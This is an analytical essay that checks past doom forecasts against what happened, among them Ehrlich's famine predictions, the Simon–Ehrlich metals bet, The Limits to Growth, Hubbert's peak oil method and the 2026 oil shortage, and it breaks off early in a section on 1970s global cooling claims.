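The famine Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 did not happen, and most of his admirers admit it. They disagree with his critics about whether the famine was averted or the prediction was a false alarm.

### What Ehrlich predicted

*The Population Bomb* (Ehrlich, 1968) predicted on its first page that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Ehrlich thought that growing more food could save many lives, but that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. The starvation forecast is easier to check than most because it gives a rough number of deaths and a decade, and it is unconditional.

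Later in the book, Ehrlich was less sure. He wrote that the scale of the famines was hard to guess, and that the misery of 1968 would last about twenty more years if the optimists were right, while massive famines would come by the early 1980s at the latest if the pessimists were. He thought the evidence favored the pessimists and advised readers to plan as if they were correct. This advice was reasonable and would have been a much better way to open the book.

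The dates also vary, but the forecast fails by any of them. In an earlier article he had put the famines "between 1970 and 1985", according to a hostile obituary in the Washington Examiner, *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). Later editions of the book extended the deadline through the 1980s.

India was Ehrlich's main example. He quotes with approval an expert, Raymond Ewell, who said that India couldn't possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. Critics often attribute the words to Ehrlich himself. Ewell was nearly right about population growth, since India added roughly 170 million people, but he was wrong about the food. Another of Ehrlich's experts, Louis Bean, thought India's grain harvest had reached its maximum, and gave two-to-one odds that it would stay between 88 and 96 million tons for the next two or three years. It reached about 99 million in 1969–70 and 108 million the year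 after.

The book also contains three scenarios, which Ehrlich calls "just possibilities, not predictions". In the first, hunger in Asia widens the Vietnam War until Chinese bombs explode off California and fallout kills more than 100 million Americans. The second ends in 1980 with a nuclear war that leaves cockroaches as the most intelligent survivors. Ehrlich calls the third cheerful and challenges readers to invent a more optimistic one. In it, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, and as many as half a billion people starve before a recovery plan begins in 1985.

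Critics who quote the scenarios in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* as prophecies ignore that he labelled them scenarios. But he also predicted disasters of the same kind, writing that the scenarios "describe the kinds of disasters that will occur", and no such disasters occurred.

Ehrlich's best-known line about Britain has also been quoted without its qualification. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, quotes the claim that England "will not exist in the year 2000" as if it came from the book. It is usually traced to a talk in London a few years later, in which Ehrlich said he would take even money on it. Those odds imply a probability of about 50 percent, which was far too high but was not a claim of certainty.

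### What happened to food and population

The figures below are rounded from estimates by the United Nations and its Food and Agriculture Organization.

| | Late 1960s | Around 1980 | Mid-2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 3.5 billion | 4.4 billion | 8.2 billion |
| Births per woman | 4.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people a year | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Food supply per person per day | 2,350 kcal | 2,500 kcal | 2,950 kcal |
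| Undernourished share of people in developing countries | About a third | Over a quarter | About a tenth |

Deaths from famine are harder to count, and estimates for a single famine can differ by a factor of two or more. A famine in China killed tens of millions, but it ended in the early 1960s, years before Ehrlich's book. Famines killed roughly 3 million people in the 1970s, between one and three million in each of the next three decades, and probably under a million in the 2010s. These numbers are terrible, but they are about a hundredth of what Ehrlich forecast.

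Ehrlich later offered a different count, suggesting in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger since 1968, according to Wikipedia's article *The Population Bomb*. But people were already dying of hunger when he wrote the book. In it, he said at least 3.5 million would starve in 1968 alone, and he cited another estimate of five million deaths a year among Indian children. He called that toll "a mere handful" compared with what was coming. Over 41 years, those rates give about 140 million and 200 million deaths, so the ordinary toll of 1968, continued without any new famine, accounts for much or all of his later total.

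His population forecast was much more accurate. At the rate he gave, a doubling every 37 years, the world would have reached 7 billion people in 2005. It reached that number in 2011.

### Why food kept up

Ehrlich discussed technology, trade and falling birth rates, which people often say he forgot, but he thought they wouldn't be enough to prevent famine. He called the new wheat and rice varieties a hopeful sign whose potential nobody could yet evaluate. He expected fertilizers and pesticides to ruin the soil. He thought the United States could not grow much more food, and that Canada and Australia would sell theirs to richer customers such as Russia. He knew that birth rates had fallen in industrial countries because parents there wanted fewer children, but he saw no sign of this in poor countries.

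Traditional wheat has long, thin stalks that fall over when fertilizer makes the ears heavier. Norman Borlaug, an American plant breeder working in Mexico, developed the new wheat by crossing his own with a short variety descended from Japanese stock. The short plants stayed upright, and more of their growth went into grain. Farmers could now apply much more fertilizer and get a much larger harvest, provided they had enough water.

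Seeds alone would not have been enough. The Breakthrough Institute's *Paul Ehrlich Was Wrong About India* lists what the Indian government added: guaranteed prices, credit, subsidized fertilizer and irrigation, and a public system for buying and storing grain. Farmers eventually grew twice as much rice on the same land and, by the 1990s, three times as much wheat. The wheat harvest jumped suddenly in the spring of 1968, while Ehrlich was finishing his book, to more than 16 million tonnes from a previous record of about 12 million.

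Ehrlich was also unlucky with birth rates. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has slowed ever since. By 2008 he attributed falling birth rates to women's education and jobs, access to contraception and the cost of raising children, as The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* reports.

His deeper mistake was to treat famine as a matter of dividing the food by the number of people. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that many famines don't work that way. Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974 than in the years just before and after, yet a famine that year killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million. Floods had cost farm laborers their wages just as the price of rice rose, so they couldn't buy the food that was available.

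In 1966, after the monsoon failed in India, the United States shipped a quarter of its wheat crop there, and relief kept the number of deaths far below that of earlier famines. Ehrlich describes those shipments as evidence of how desperate things had become, but they were also evidence that governments could feed people through a terrible harvest.

### Whether the Green Revolution averted a famine

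The spread of the new seeds, fertilizer and irrigation became known as the Green Revolution. In a 2003 paper in *Science*, the economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated its effects by modeling world food markets as if developing countries had received no improved crop varieties after 1965. By 2000, food prices would have been 35 to 66% higher, and people in developing countries would have had 13 to 14% less food each, leaving them with about as much as they had in 1980. Another 32 to 42 million small children would have been malnourished.

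The new crops prevented a great deal of hunger, and some of those children would have died without them. But this is a long way from hundreds of millions of people starving in the 1970s. The gap is partly because the model allows farmers to plow more land and countries to trade more grain when prices rise. The model is less informative about a run of disastrous harvests, and without the new wheat, a bad drought in the early 1970s could well have caused a major famine in South Asia. Ehrlich was probably warning about a real danger but exaggerated it many times over.

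He also expected extra food to provide only a "stay of execution" unless governments controlled population. But evidence suggests that the Green Revolution slowed population growth by raising incomes, which led parents to have fewer children. In 2021 Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Wingender estimated that delaying it by ten years would have left developing countries with about 220 million more people by 2010.

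Ehrlich's book didn't bring about the Green Revolution, which was under way before the book came out in 1968. Borlaug started work in Mexico in 1944, and Indian scientists were testing his wheat by 1963. India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966. That year, breeders in the Philippines also released the first of the new rice varieties.

Warnings older than Ehrlich's have a better claim to have encouraged crop research. Kovarik traces Ehrlich's ideas to two bestsellers of 1948, William Vogt's *Road to Survival* and Fairfield Osborn's *Our Plundered Planet*. Fear of hunger, and of the communism that might follow it, helped persuade American foundations and governments to keep paying for crop research in the 1950s and 1960s. Borlaug shared some of that fear. In his 1970 Nobel lecture, he called the Green Revolution a temporary reprieve and said that population control was still essential.

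### Forced sterilization

Ehrlich's advice was riskier than his forecast. He wanted population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". He preferred the one of his three scenarios in which the United States cuts off food to India. If the government had followed this advice, it would have cut off that food a few years before India could feed itself.

Indian officials did use compulsion. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency, and her son Sanjay began a mass sterilization campaign. According to the Breakthrough Institute, local officials with quotas to fill rounded men up or threatened to take away their jobs, food rations and housing permits. The institute counts more than 6 million sterilizations in 1976, while a 1977 NBC broadcast included in a Retro Report documentary gives more than 8 million. The smaller figure probably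 covers only men. An official inquiry later recorded almost 1,800 deaths.

In *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (*Nature*, 2026), the geographer Danny Dorling writes that Ehrlich's work with his wife, Anne, encouraged both the Indian sterilizations and China's one-child policy, and that Ehrlich never expressed regret. The book made such policies more respectable, but India had had an official birth control program since 1951, and Ehrlich reports that Indian officials were already discussing compulsory sterilization for fathers of three. The Chinese policy owed more to Song Jian, a missile engineer who came across European computer models of population and resources in 1978. By then China's birth rate had fallen by about half in less than ten years.

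The Indian campaign seems to have achieved very little. The population grew by about 24% between 1971 and 1981, much as it had in the decade before. This is a crude test, because the campaign came halfway through the decade. But voters also voted Gandhi out of office in 1977, and many Indians distrusted family planning for years afterwards. Dorling, however, credits *The Population Bomb* with helping to make contraception and abortion more widely available, which improved the health of many women.

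### Whether Ehrlich was early

Ehrlich died on March 13, 2026, at 93. In the Washington Examiner, Timothy Carney wrote that all of Ehrlich's predictions had proved wrong, which is unfair because the one about population did not. The MAHB's *Tributes to Paul R. Ehrlich* (2026), a collection from an organization he founded, quotes admirers who grant that he got dates and details wrong. One of them, Elisabeth Robson, writes that he was "early, not wrong".

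Ehrlich took much the same view. Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) argued in *The Population Bomb Revisited* that the basic message of *The Population Bomb* had become even more important. Kovarik reports that Ehrlich said in the same year that the book had been "way too optimistic" because it had not allowed for problems such as climate change.

Ehrlich argued in 1968 that farmers in poor countries were already failing to keep up with population growth. They soon began to outpace it, so a famine in 2050 would not show that he was right but early. Climate change or exhausted soils may yet cause famines, but the case for expecting them has to rest on today's evidence about climate and soils.

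### The bet with Julian Simon

Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren summed up environmental impact in the equation *I* = *P* × *A* × *T*, where *P* is the number of people, *A* is consumption per person, and *T* is the damage technology does per unit consumed. Dorling objects that *A* is total consumption divided by *P*, so population cancels out. The algebra is correct, but total consumption still depends on how many people are consuming.

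The economist Julian Simon had a better objection. He thought *T* would not stay the same while *P* grew. More people would have more ideas, and when a material became scarce, its high price would give them a reason to find more of it or use something else. In 1980 he offered to bet that the price of any raw material would fall.

Ehrlich, Holdren and a colleague, John Harte, accepted. They chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. Ten years later, the two sides would price the same quantities again, adjusting for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the metals were worth more than the original $1,000, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they were worth less. Simon could therefore win no more than $1,000, but his possible losses had no limit.

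In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07, the figure Kovarik gives. All five metals had become cheaper, and the set that had cost $1,000 was now worth $423.93, about 58% less. The world's population had grown by more than 800 million in the meantime.

Simon was partly lucky. Metal prices were high in 1980, a deep recession followed, and in 1985 the cartel that had been holding up the price of tin collapsed. In 2010 the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski calculated that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 61% of all ten-year periods since 1900.

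That result is weaker than it sounds. Most of the periods overlap, and a century contains only ten separate decades. Prices also tended to rise slowly over many years and then crash, so Ehrlich could win most of the bets without metals becoming much more expensive in the long run. But the result does show that one decade's prices were weak evidence for either side. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that by 2011, after years of heavy Chinese demand, Simon would have been losing on four of the five metals. The decade after the bet would have suited Simon, though. Kovarik writes that the metals' prices rose in the 1990s, but copper, nickel and tin all cost less in 2000 than in 1990, even before adjusting for inflation.

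Simon's followers now use a different measure. Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy calculate how long an average worker has to work to buy each of fifty commodities, and find that this time fell by about 70% between 1980 and 2023. Much of the fall is due to rising wages, so the measure is more useful for judging whether people can afford what they need than whether the materials are running out. Pooley and Tupy also publish an "abundance index" that multiplies the gain by population growth. The index would double if population doubled and nothing became cheaper, so it can't be used to show that population growth is harmless.

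The price of tungsten was weak evidence about famine for either side. Ehrlich said he would have preferred an environmental measure, and in 1995 he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen trends, including global temperature and the amount of farmland per person. Simon refused because the trends measured people's surroundings, and he wanted to bet on how well people were living.

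### How *The Limits to Growth* produces a collapse

*The Limits to Growth* came out in 1972. Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, a European think tank. Its reputation for failure comes largely from one table, which shows how long the known reserves of various minerals would last if consumption kept growing. If reserves would last *S* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, they last

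ln(1 + *rS*) / *r* years.

For copper, *S* was 36 years and *r* was 4.6%, which gives 21 years. Critics took this as a prediction that copper would run out in the early 1990s. But the same table also covers reserves five times as large, because the writers expected miners to find more. Even those reserves would last only 48 years, which was their point about exponential growth. They were still too pessimistic about copper. Miners have since extracted more than 600 million tonnes, about twice the reserves listed in 1972, and known reserves are now about three times as large as they were then.

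The main argument rests on World3, which has five linked parts: population, industry, food, pollution and nonrenewable resources. Population and industry grow exponentially, because more people have more children and more factories can build more factories. As miners use up the best ores, extraction takes a growing share of the world's machines and factories, leaving fewer to make replacements for those that wear out.

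A simplified version shows how growth turns into decline. In World3 it takes three dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year, and industrial capital lasts 14 years on average. Suppose people invest a third of what industry produces, and let *f* be the share of capital that extraction takes. Capital then grows each year by

(1/3) × (1 − *f*)/3 − 1/14.

| Resources left | Share of capital taken by extraction (*f*) | Growth of capital per year |
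|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | +3.4% |
| 40% | 20% | +1.7% |
| 30% | 50% | −1.6% |

In the model, industry starts to shrink while about a third of the resources are still in the ground. Farms depend on industry for fertilizer and machinery, so the food supply falls next. Population keeps growing for a while, because many young people have yet to have children, and then the death rate rises.

*The Limits to Growth* called its model runs scenarios because the size of the world's resources and the future actions of governments were unknown. The runs were meant to show whether the system would level off gently or overshoot and crash. When resources were doubled, industry grew for longer and pollution, rather than resource depletion, caused the collapse. There was no collapse in runs where people stopped population and industry from growing. But the book also makes a conditional forecast.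 If the growth trends of 1972 continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most likely result would be a sudden decline in population and industry.

World3 has no prices, so nothing in the model gives people a reason to look for substitutes when a material becomes scarce. Simon relied on that incentive. In 1973 researchers at the University of Sussex added steady improvements of a percent or two a year in resource supplies, pollution control and farming, and the collapse moved into the distant future. Their assumption was no better proven than the original one. The exercise shows that the collapse depends on whether technology improves as steadily as demand grows, which the model can't determine.

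### Comparing World3 with the data

In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner compared thirty years of data with three of the 1972 runs from *The Limits to Growth*. The world had stayed close to the standard run, in which nobody changes course and resources run short. In that run population, industry and pollution all grow until well after 2000, as they did in reality, so a model that forecast endless growth could have passed the same test. Supporters still often cite the comparison as proof that the book was right.

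Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and a 2004 version of the model. The standard run was no longer among the best fits; two other runs were closer to the data, one with twice the resources and one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both, but only the first ends in a steep collapse. Because the two runs hardly differ before 2020, Herrington could say little about which one the world is following.

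In 2023, Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit data up to 2022. Their version still overshoots and collapses, starting within about a decade, because resources run short. They warn that their adjustments are valid only while the curves are rising, since people would reorganize their economies in a collapse. They also kept the equations that produce the collapse, so it is not very surprising that their version still shows one.

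Some of these claims can already be checked. In the original standard run, industrial output per person begins to fall around 2015, but it was still rising in the early 2020s, so that run's timing looks wrong. If Nebel's version is right, there should be a clear decline by the mid-2030s. In Herrington's run with doubled resources, the steep fall comes around 2040. The hundred-year period in the book ends in 2072.

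## Peak oil

Peak oil is the idea that world oil output will reach a maximum and then fall for good. The forecasters who thought the peak was near had an advantage over Ehrlich, because their method had already produced a famous correct prediction for the United States. The method later failed for the world, and then for the United States too.

### Hubbert's curve

In March 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, told an oil industry meeting in Texas that American oil output would peak within about fifteen years. In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) reasoned that the output of a finite resource begins and ends at zero, and that the area under the curve of output over time can't exceed the total amount people will ever recover. Someone who knows that total and how output has grown so far therefore has few ways to draw the rest of the curve.

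Hubbert drew his 1956 curves by hand. In later work he used the logistic equation, and most of his followers have done the same. Let *Q* be all the oil produced so far, *U* all the oil that will ever be recoverable, and *r* the rate at which output grows in the early years. Output per year is then

d*Q*/d*t* = *rQ*(1 − *Q*/*U*).

While *Q* is small, the bracket is close to 1 and output grows exponentially. As *Q* approaches *U*, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does output. Output peaks at *rU*/4 when *Q* is half of *U*, and the decline afterwards is a mirror image of the rise.

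Geologists estimated *U* for the United States at around 150 billion barrels, which put the peak at about 1965. Hubbert then supposed that the true figure was 50 billion barrels higher, which delayed the predicted peak only until about 1970. Crash Watcher's *Refining peak oil rosy scenario part 2* (2010) quotes his description of the extra oil as "an amount equal to eight East Texas oil fields". According to AAPG Explorer's *Hubbert's curve piqued interest*, he chose the 50 billion arbitrarily, to allow for better exploration and drilling.

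American output peaked in 1970 at 3.5 billion barrels a year, compared with the 3 billion or so that Hubbert had expected. His rivals at the US Geological Survey had been far more optimistic. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy* describes Hubbert's long conflict at the survey with Vincent McKelvey, who became its director in 1971. *Our Petroleum Predicament*, on the energy and environment website Resilience, lists a 1961 estimate of 407 to 507 billion barrels for *U*, the total recoverable oil, which is more than double Hubbert's higher figure.

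Hubbert expected nuclear power to replace oil and coal and to last for thousands of years, so he was not predicting doom. Other people later added the prediction of collapse.

### Why the date is so uncertain

Suppose the world has used 1,000 billion barrels of oil and uses another 30 billion a year. If *U*, the total that will ever be produced, is 2,000 billion, half the oil has been used and the peak is today. If *U* is 3,000 billion, the halfway point is another 500 billion barrels away, or about 17 years at the present rate. On a logistic curve output rises until the peak, so the halfway point would come slightly sooner.

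| *U* (billion barrels) | Years to peak at constant output | Years to peak on the logistic curve | Output at the peak (billion barrels a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 3,000 | 17 | 15 | 34 |
| 4,000 | 33 | 27 | 40 |

People who expected an early peak found this arithmetic reassuring, since doubling the world's oil would delay the peak by less than thirty years. But it also means that a forecaster must know *U* quite accurately to name the right decade. If the true figure is 2,500 billion, a forecast that uses 2,000 billion will put the peak about eight years too early.

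The production figures themselves reveal little about *U* until late in the process. In the early years output is close to *rQ*, whatever *U* may be, so a country with 200 billion barrels and one with 2,000 billion can have almost identical histories. Once growth slows, there is a way to estimate *U* from the data. Dividing the equation by *Q* gives

(d*Q*/d*t*)/*Q* = *r*(1 − *Q*/*U*),

so a graph of annual output as a share of all past output, plotted against *Q*, should be a straight line that reaches zero at *U*. Kenneth Deffeyes, a geologist who had worked with Hubbert at Shell, used this method to date the world peak, half jokingly, to Thanksgiving Day 2005.

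The line stays straight only if *U* stays the same. But *U* is the amount of oil people can recover, not the amount in the ground, and companies typically recover only about a third of the oil in a field. If better techniques raise that share from 30% to 40%, *U* grows by a third without anyone finding a new field. Higher prices also raise *U*, because they make it worthwhile to extract oil that used to cost too much. At the end of 2002 the *Oil & Gas Journal* raised its estimate of Canada's reserves from about 5 billion barrels to 180 billion. It had decided that companies could now profitably extract the oil in Alberta's tar sands, which people had known about for over a century.

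A forecaster can avoid this problem by forecasting only "conventional" oil, roughly the kind that flows from an ordinary well, which excludes sources such as tar sands. This makes *U* more stable, but a peak in conventional oil is then no longer a reason to expect a general oil shortage.

### From a peak to a collapse

Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less accurate than his forecast for the United States. In 1956 he estimated that the world would ultimately produce 1,250 billion barrels of oil, and he expected output to peak around 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. In 2000 the world produced about twice that, and output was still rising.

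The best-known later forecast came from two oil-industry geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, in *Scientific American*. *The End of Cheap Oil* (Campbell and Laherrère, 1998) argued that the important date is when production begins to taper off, not when oil runs out. The world had used about 800 billion barrels of conventional oil, and they thought about 1,000 billion remained. They distrusted official reserve figures, partly because several members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had announced huge increases in the 1980s, when larger reserves could earn them larger export quotas. At the 1998 rate of use, the world would have used half of its conventional oil by early in the next decade. Campbell and Laherrère allowed some margin and predicted that "the decline will begin before 2010".

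They wrote this when oil was cheap and few people were worried. In *Revisiting "The End of Cheap Oil"*, Laherrère quotes a summary that contrasts the article with industry reports predicting another fifty years of cheap oil.

In a paper of October 2000, Campbell predicted soaring prices, imminent shortage and recession. In *Peak Oil*, a revised version of that paper, Campbell (2002) admits that events "did not unfold as expected" but maintains that the general picture of the resource was still valid. In a 2002 interview, he named war, starvation, recession and possibly even the extinction of *Homo sapiens* as consequences of running short. That was fully a prediction of doom, though he gave no date or probability for the extinction.

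Others went further. A profile of Campbell on the website Resilience mentions DieOff.org, one of the first sites about peak oil, which predicted that industrial civilization would collapse and kill much of humanity. Campbell himself stressed that peak oil was not necessarily a doomsday scenario, but in 2014 he wrote in *A geological turning point* that by the middle of the century the Earth could sustain only about half the number of people then alive, if they went on living as they did. His estimate depends on that condition, since the Earth could sustain more people if they lived more modestly.

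For several years, oil prices seemed to support his forecast. When the price approached $50 a barrel in August 2004, a moment he had been predicting for about 15 years, he shrieked with joy, according to *Dire Prophecy* (2004), a newspaper profile reprinted by Resilience. Prices kept rising, and on July 3, 2008 Brent crude, the main international benchmark, closed at $146.08, which Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026) still lists as the record.

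However, a price can rise for reasons other than a permanent shortage. China's demand was growing quickly, and exporters had little spare capacity. By the end of 2008, a recession had brought the price below $40. Matthew Simmons, an investment banker, thought that Saudi Arabia was running out of easily produced oil. He had bet the journalist John Tierney $5,000 that oil would average at least $200 in 2010, in 2005 dollars. It averaged about $71, so Simmons did even worse than Ehrlich had in his bet on metals.

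### Shale

Geologists had known for decades that shale and similar rocks in North Dakota and Texas held a lot of oil, but the rock is so dense that the oil barely moves through it, and an ordinary well yields almost nothing. In the 2000s American companies combined two older techniques. They drilled down to the layer of rock and then sideways along it for a mile or more. Then they pumped in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock and hold the cracks open. Companies had first made this profitable with natural gas, and the high oil prices of 2005 to 2014 gave them the money and the motive to try it on oil.

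American crude output fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to 5 million in 2008, but it passed the old peak in 2018 and reached about 13.6 million in 2025. Wikipedia's *Hubbert peak theory* gives a *U* of 200 billion barrels and an *r* of 6% for Hubbert's higher estimate. The logistic curve with those values puts American output in 2025 at about 1.1 million barrels a day, about a twelfth of the actual figure.

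A forecast of declining natural gas production also failed. In 2007 Laherrère predicted that American output, which he thought had peaked in 2001 at 20.6 trillion cubic feet, would fall to about 12 trillion by 2020. According to WordDisk's *Jean Laherrere*, output had reached 28.8 trillion by 2017. His forecast included unconventional gas, so a narrow definition of gas doesn't explain the error.

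The optimists of the 1960s had not foreseen shale either. American wells have now produced roughly 250 billion barrels, and companies count about 45 billion more as proven reserves. The total of about 300 billion is about 50 percent above Hubbert's higher estimate but well below the 1961 range of 407 to 507 billion. Further advances could still bring it into that range.

Some geologists regard shale as a final, temporary rise in oil production that does not refute the peak oil forecasts. A typical shale well's output falls by well over half in the first year, so companies have to keep drilling to keep production level, and they drill the best sites first. Shale output may therefore fall faster than it rose. But that would be a new forecast, about a resource the earlier forecasters left out.

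### What came true

Campbell and Laherrère were partly right about conventional crude. The International Energy Agency reported in 2010 that output of conventional crude had peaked in 2006 at about 70 million barrels a day. In 2018 it revised the date to 2008. The dates differ because output was almost flat over those years. Output has stayed below the peak since.

However, they expected conventional output to decline, and it levelled off instead. Conventional wells have produced roughly 700 billion barrels since 1998. If *U* were really 1,800 billion, more than 80% of the conventional oil would now be gone, and on a logistic curve output would have dropped to little more than half its peak. Output had fallen by only a few percent before the war of 2026. It is also unclear whether geology caused the plateau. OPEC members often hold back oil they could pump in order to support the price, and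 shale drew investment that might have gone into conventional fields.

The article's title has proved more accurate than its forecast. Oil averaged about $13 a barrel in 1998, or about $25 in today's money, and has rarely been that cheap since.

Total supply kept growing, from about 75 million barrels a day in 1998 to about 106 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is implied by the IEA forecast in Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 oil demand forecast amid Hormuz disruption* (2026). The collapse didn't happen, although the price rise did some harm. The economist James Hamilton argued in 2009 that the American recession would have started later without the price rise.

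### The shortage of 2026

A sudden shortage did come in 2026, but war caused it rather than depletion. Fighting between Iran and the United States and Israel closed most of the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet from the Persian Gulf. In early April, 3.8 million barrels of oil and related products a day were passing through it, down from over 20 million before the war, according to Axios' *Iran war projected to bring first oil demand drop since COVID* (2026). Brent crude rose from $59.96 a barrel on January 7 to $118.35 on March 31, and was still at $95.66 on November 30. That followed its first monthly fall since June, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls and marks first monthly loss since June* (2026).

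Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) reports that world supply from March to September averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier. That is a loss of about 7.5%. On a logistic curve with an *r* of 6%, output would take more than nine years after the peak to fall that far. The world has therefore just gone through roughly the first nine years of the forecasters' decline in a few weeks. Fuel became very expensive and the economic outlook worsened, but industrial civilization did not collapse.

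It is an imperfect test. Xinhua's *IEA cuts 2026 global oil demand forecast* (2026) reports that people used 507 million barrels of stored oil between February and August, which they could not keep doing for decades. They also expected the strait to reopen eventually, and by October supply had recovered to 105.4 million barrels a day. On the other hand, a slow decline would give people more time than they had in 2026 to build electric cars and drill elsewhere. What happened in 2026 makes a quick collapse after a peak look very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence of what a permanent decline would do to poor countries that import all their oil.

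### The dispute over demand

Most forecasters now argue about when demand for oil will peak. In all three scenarios the IEA published in 2024, it peaked before 2030. American officials accused the agency of politicizing energy, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the idea of peak demand "nonsensical", as EnergyNow (2025) reports. In November 2025 the agency brought back a scenario it had dropped after 2019, in which demand rises to 113 million barrels a day by 2050. According to Argus Media's *IEA's WEO brings back no-peak oil scenario* (2025), the agency said the scenario was worth revisiting now that the pandemic was over. Outsiders can't tell how much political pressure influenced the decision.

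The revived scenario is a conditional forecast that assumes governments adopt no policies beyond those already in force, not even ones they have firmly planned. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the agency's main scenarios changed little in its 2026 outlook, and Blum (2026), in *As attention spans move on from Iran and oil*, cites a projected peak by 2030. The outlook also has a new case in which countries respond to the war by using less imported fuel. This could cut oil demand by about 4% by 2035, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*.

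OPEC expects no peak. It forecasts demand of 113.3 million barrels a day in 2030, and Novruz's *OPEC* (2026) reports a forecast of 124.1 million for 2050. MarineLink's *OPEC Maintains Robust Oil Growth Forecast Over Next Four Years* (2026) points out that OPEC's members depend on oil for much of their government income. They therefore have an interest in persuading investors that demand will last, which is a reason to check OPEC's figures but doesn't make them wrong. The two organizations also count somewhat different things as oil, which explains part of the gap between their forecasts.

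The IEA and OPEC disagree even about the present. *Energy agency lowers world oil demand forecast for the year* (Chapman, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the IEA expected demand to fall by 2.6 million barrels a day over the year. *OPEC sees global oil demand growth at 0.2 mb/d in 2026* (Enerdata, 2026) reports that OPEC expected it to rise by 0.2 million. The longer forecasts should be easier to score. For OPEC to be right about 2030, demand would have to grow by about 8 million barrels a day in five years, and the first of those years has been very bad for demand.

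If the IEA is right, a graph of world oil output may one day look much like Hubbert's curve, with a long rise, a peak and a long fall. People may then say that the peak oil forecasters were right but early. The price of oil would be better evidence of whether they were right than the shape of the curve. A peak caused by exhausted fields should make oil expensive, while a peak caused by electric cars should leave producers struggling to sell their oil.

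### What a correct prediction was worth

Campbell and Laherrère had good reason to trust Hubbert's method in 1998, because American output had been falling for most of three decades, more or less as he had predicted. But his correct prediction of a peak in 1970 was a weaker test of the method than it seemed, because he had offered two dates, and the correct one depended on 50 billion barrels that he had added to his estimate of recoverable oil by guesswork.

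The United States was also an unusually favorable case. Companies had drilled it more thoroughly than any other country, and when their wells declined, refiners could buy cheaper oil from abroad and had little reason to pay for American oil that was hard to extract. *U* therefore stayed close to Hubbert's estimate. The world as a whole can't import oil, so when supply became tight in the 2000s, the price rose until the difficult oil was worth extracting. This then raised American production too, contrary to Hubbert's forecast.

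Forecasts of an oil shortage had a poor record long before Campbell. In 1920 the US Geological Survey put the world's recoverable oil at 60 billion barrels, about what the world now uses in two years. Someone in 2008 who knew no geology, but dismissed forecasts of a shortage because earlier ones had failed, would have made a better forecast than Campbell. The same reasoning in 1956 would have led them to dismiss Hubbert's forecast that American output would peak, which it did fourteen years later.

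## Global cooling

Ehrlich and Campbell published their forecasts and defended them for years, but people dispute whether scientists ever forecast global cooling.

*A Skeptic's Guide to Environmental Alarmism* (Defant, 2026) lists global cooling among environmental alarms, along with Ehrlich's famines. Andy May, a critic of climate science, asks why anyone should believe climate scientists who say the world is warming dangerously, when fifty or sixty years ago they said it was cooling dangerously. If they did say that, it would count against climate forecasts much more directly than a failed forecast of famine does, because researchers in the same field would have been wrong about the same question.

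### Reasons to expect cooling, and reasons to expect warming

The Earth had been cooling slightly. In 1963 the American climatologist J. Murray Mitchell averaged readings from nearly 200 weather stations and found that temperatures had risen from the 1880s until about 1940 and had fallen since. Scientists at the time estimated the drop at 0.3 to 0.4°C. A later reconstruction, which May reproduces, shows a global drop of only about 0.09°C between 1944 and 1977. Most of the cooling was in the northern hemisphere, and in 1976 two researchers reported that the southern hemisphere had been warming.

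Two kinds of pollution were pushing the temperature in opposite directions. Carbon dioxide warms the Earth by trapping heat. Measurements that Charles David Keeling began in 1957 showed that it was building up in the atmosphere, and in 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that doubling it would warm the Earth by about 2°C. Aerosols, fine particles such as dust, smoke and sulphates, mostly cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. At a symposium in 1968, the climatologist Reid Bryson showed that dust in the Caucasus had increased along with the output of the Russian economy, and argued that such pollution could explain the cooling. Mitchell, on the same panel, calculated that there was too little of it to do so, though he thought the cooling from aerosols might one day exceed the warming from carbon dioxide.

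Rain washes aerosols out of the lower air within a week or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. By the formula used earlier for CFCs, the quantity of aerosols in the air levels off at *E* × *τ*, and *τ* is so short that this happens almost as soon as emissions level off. Carbon dioxide keeps accumulating, so for aerosol cooling to outweigh carbon dioxide warming in the long run, people would have had to emit more aerosols every year.

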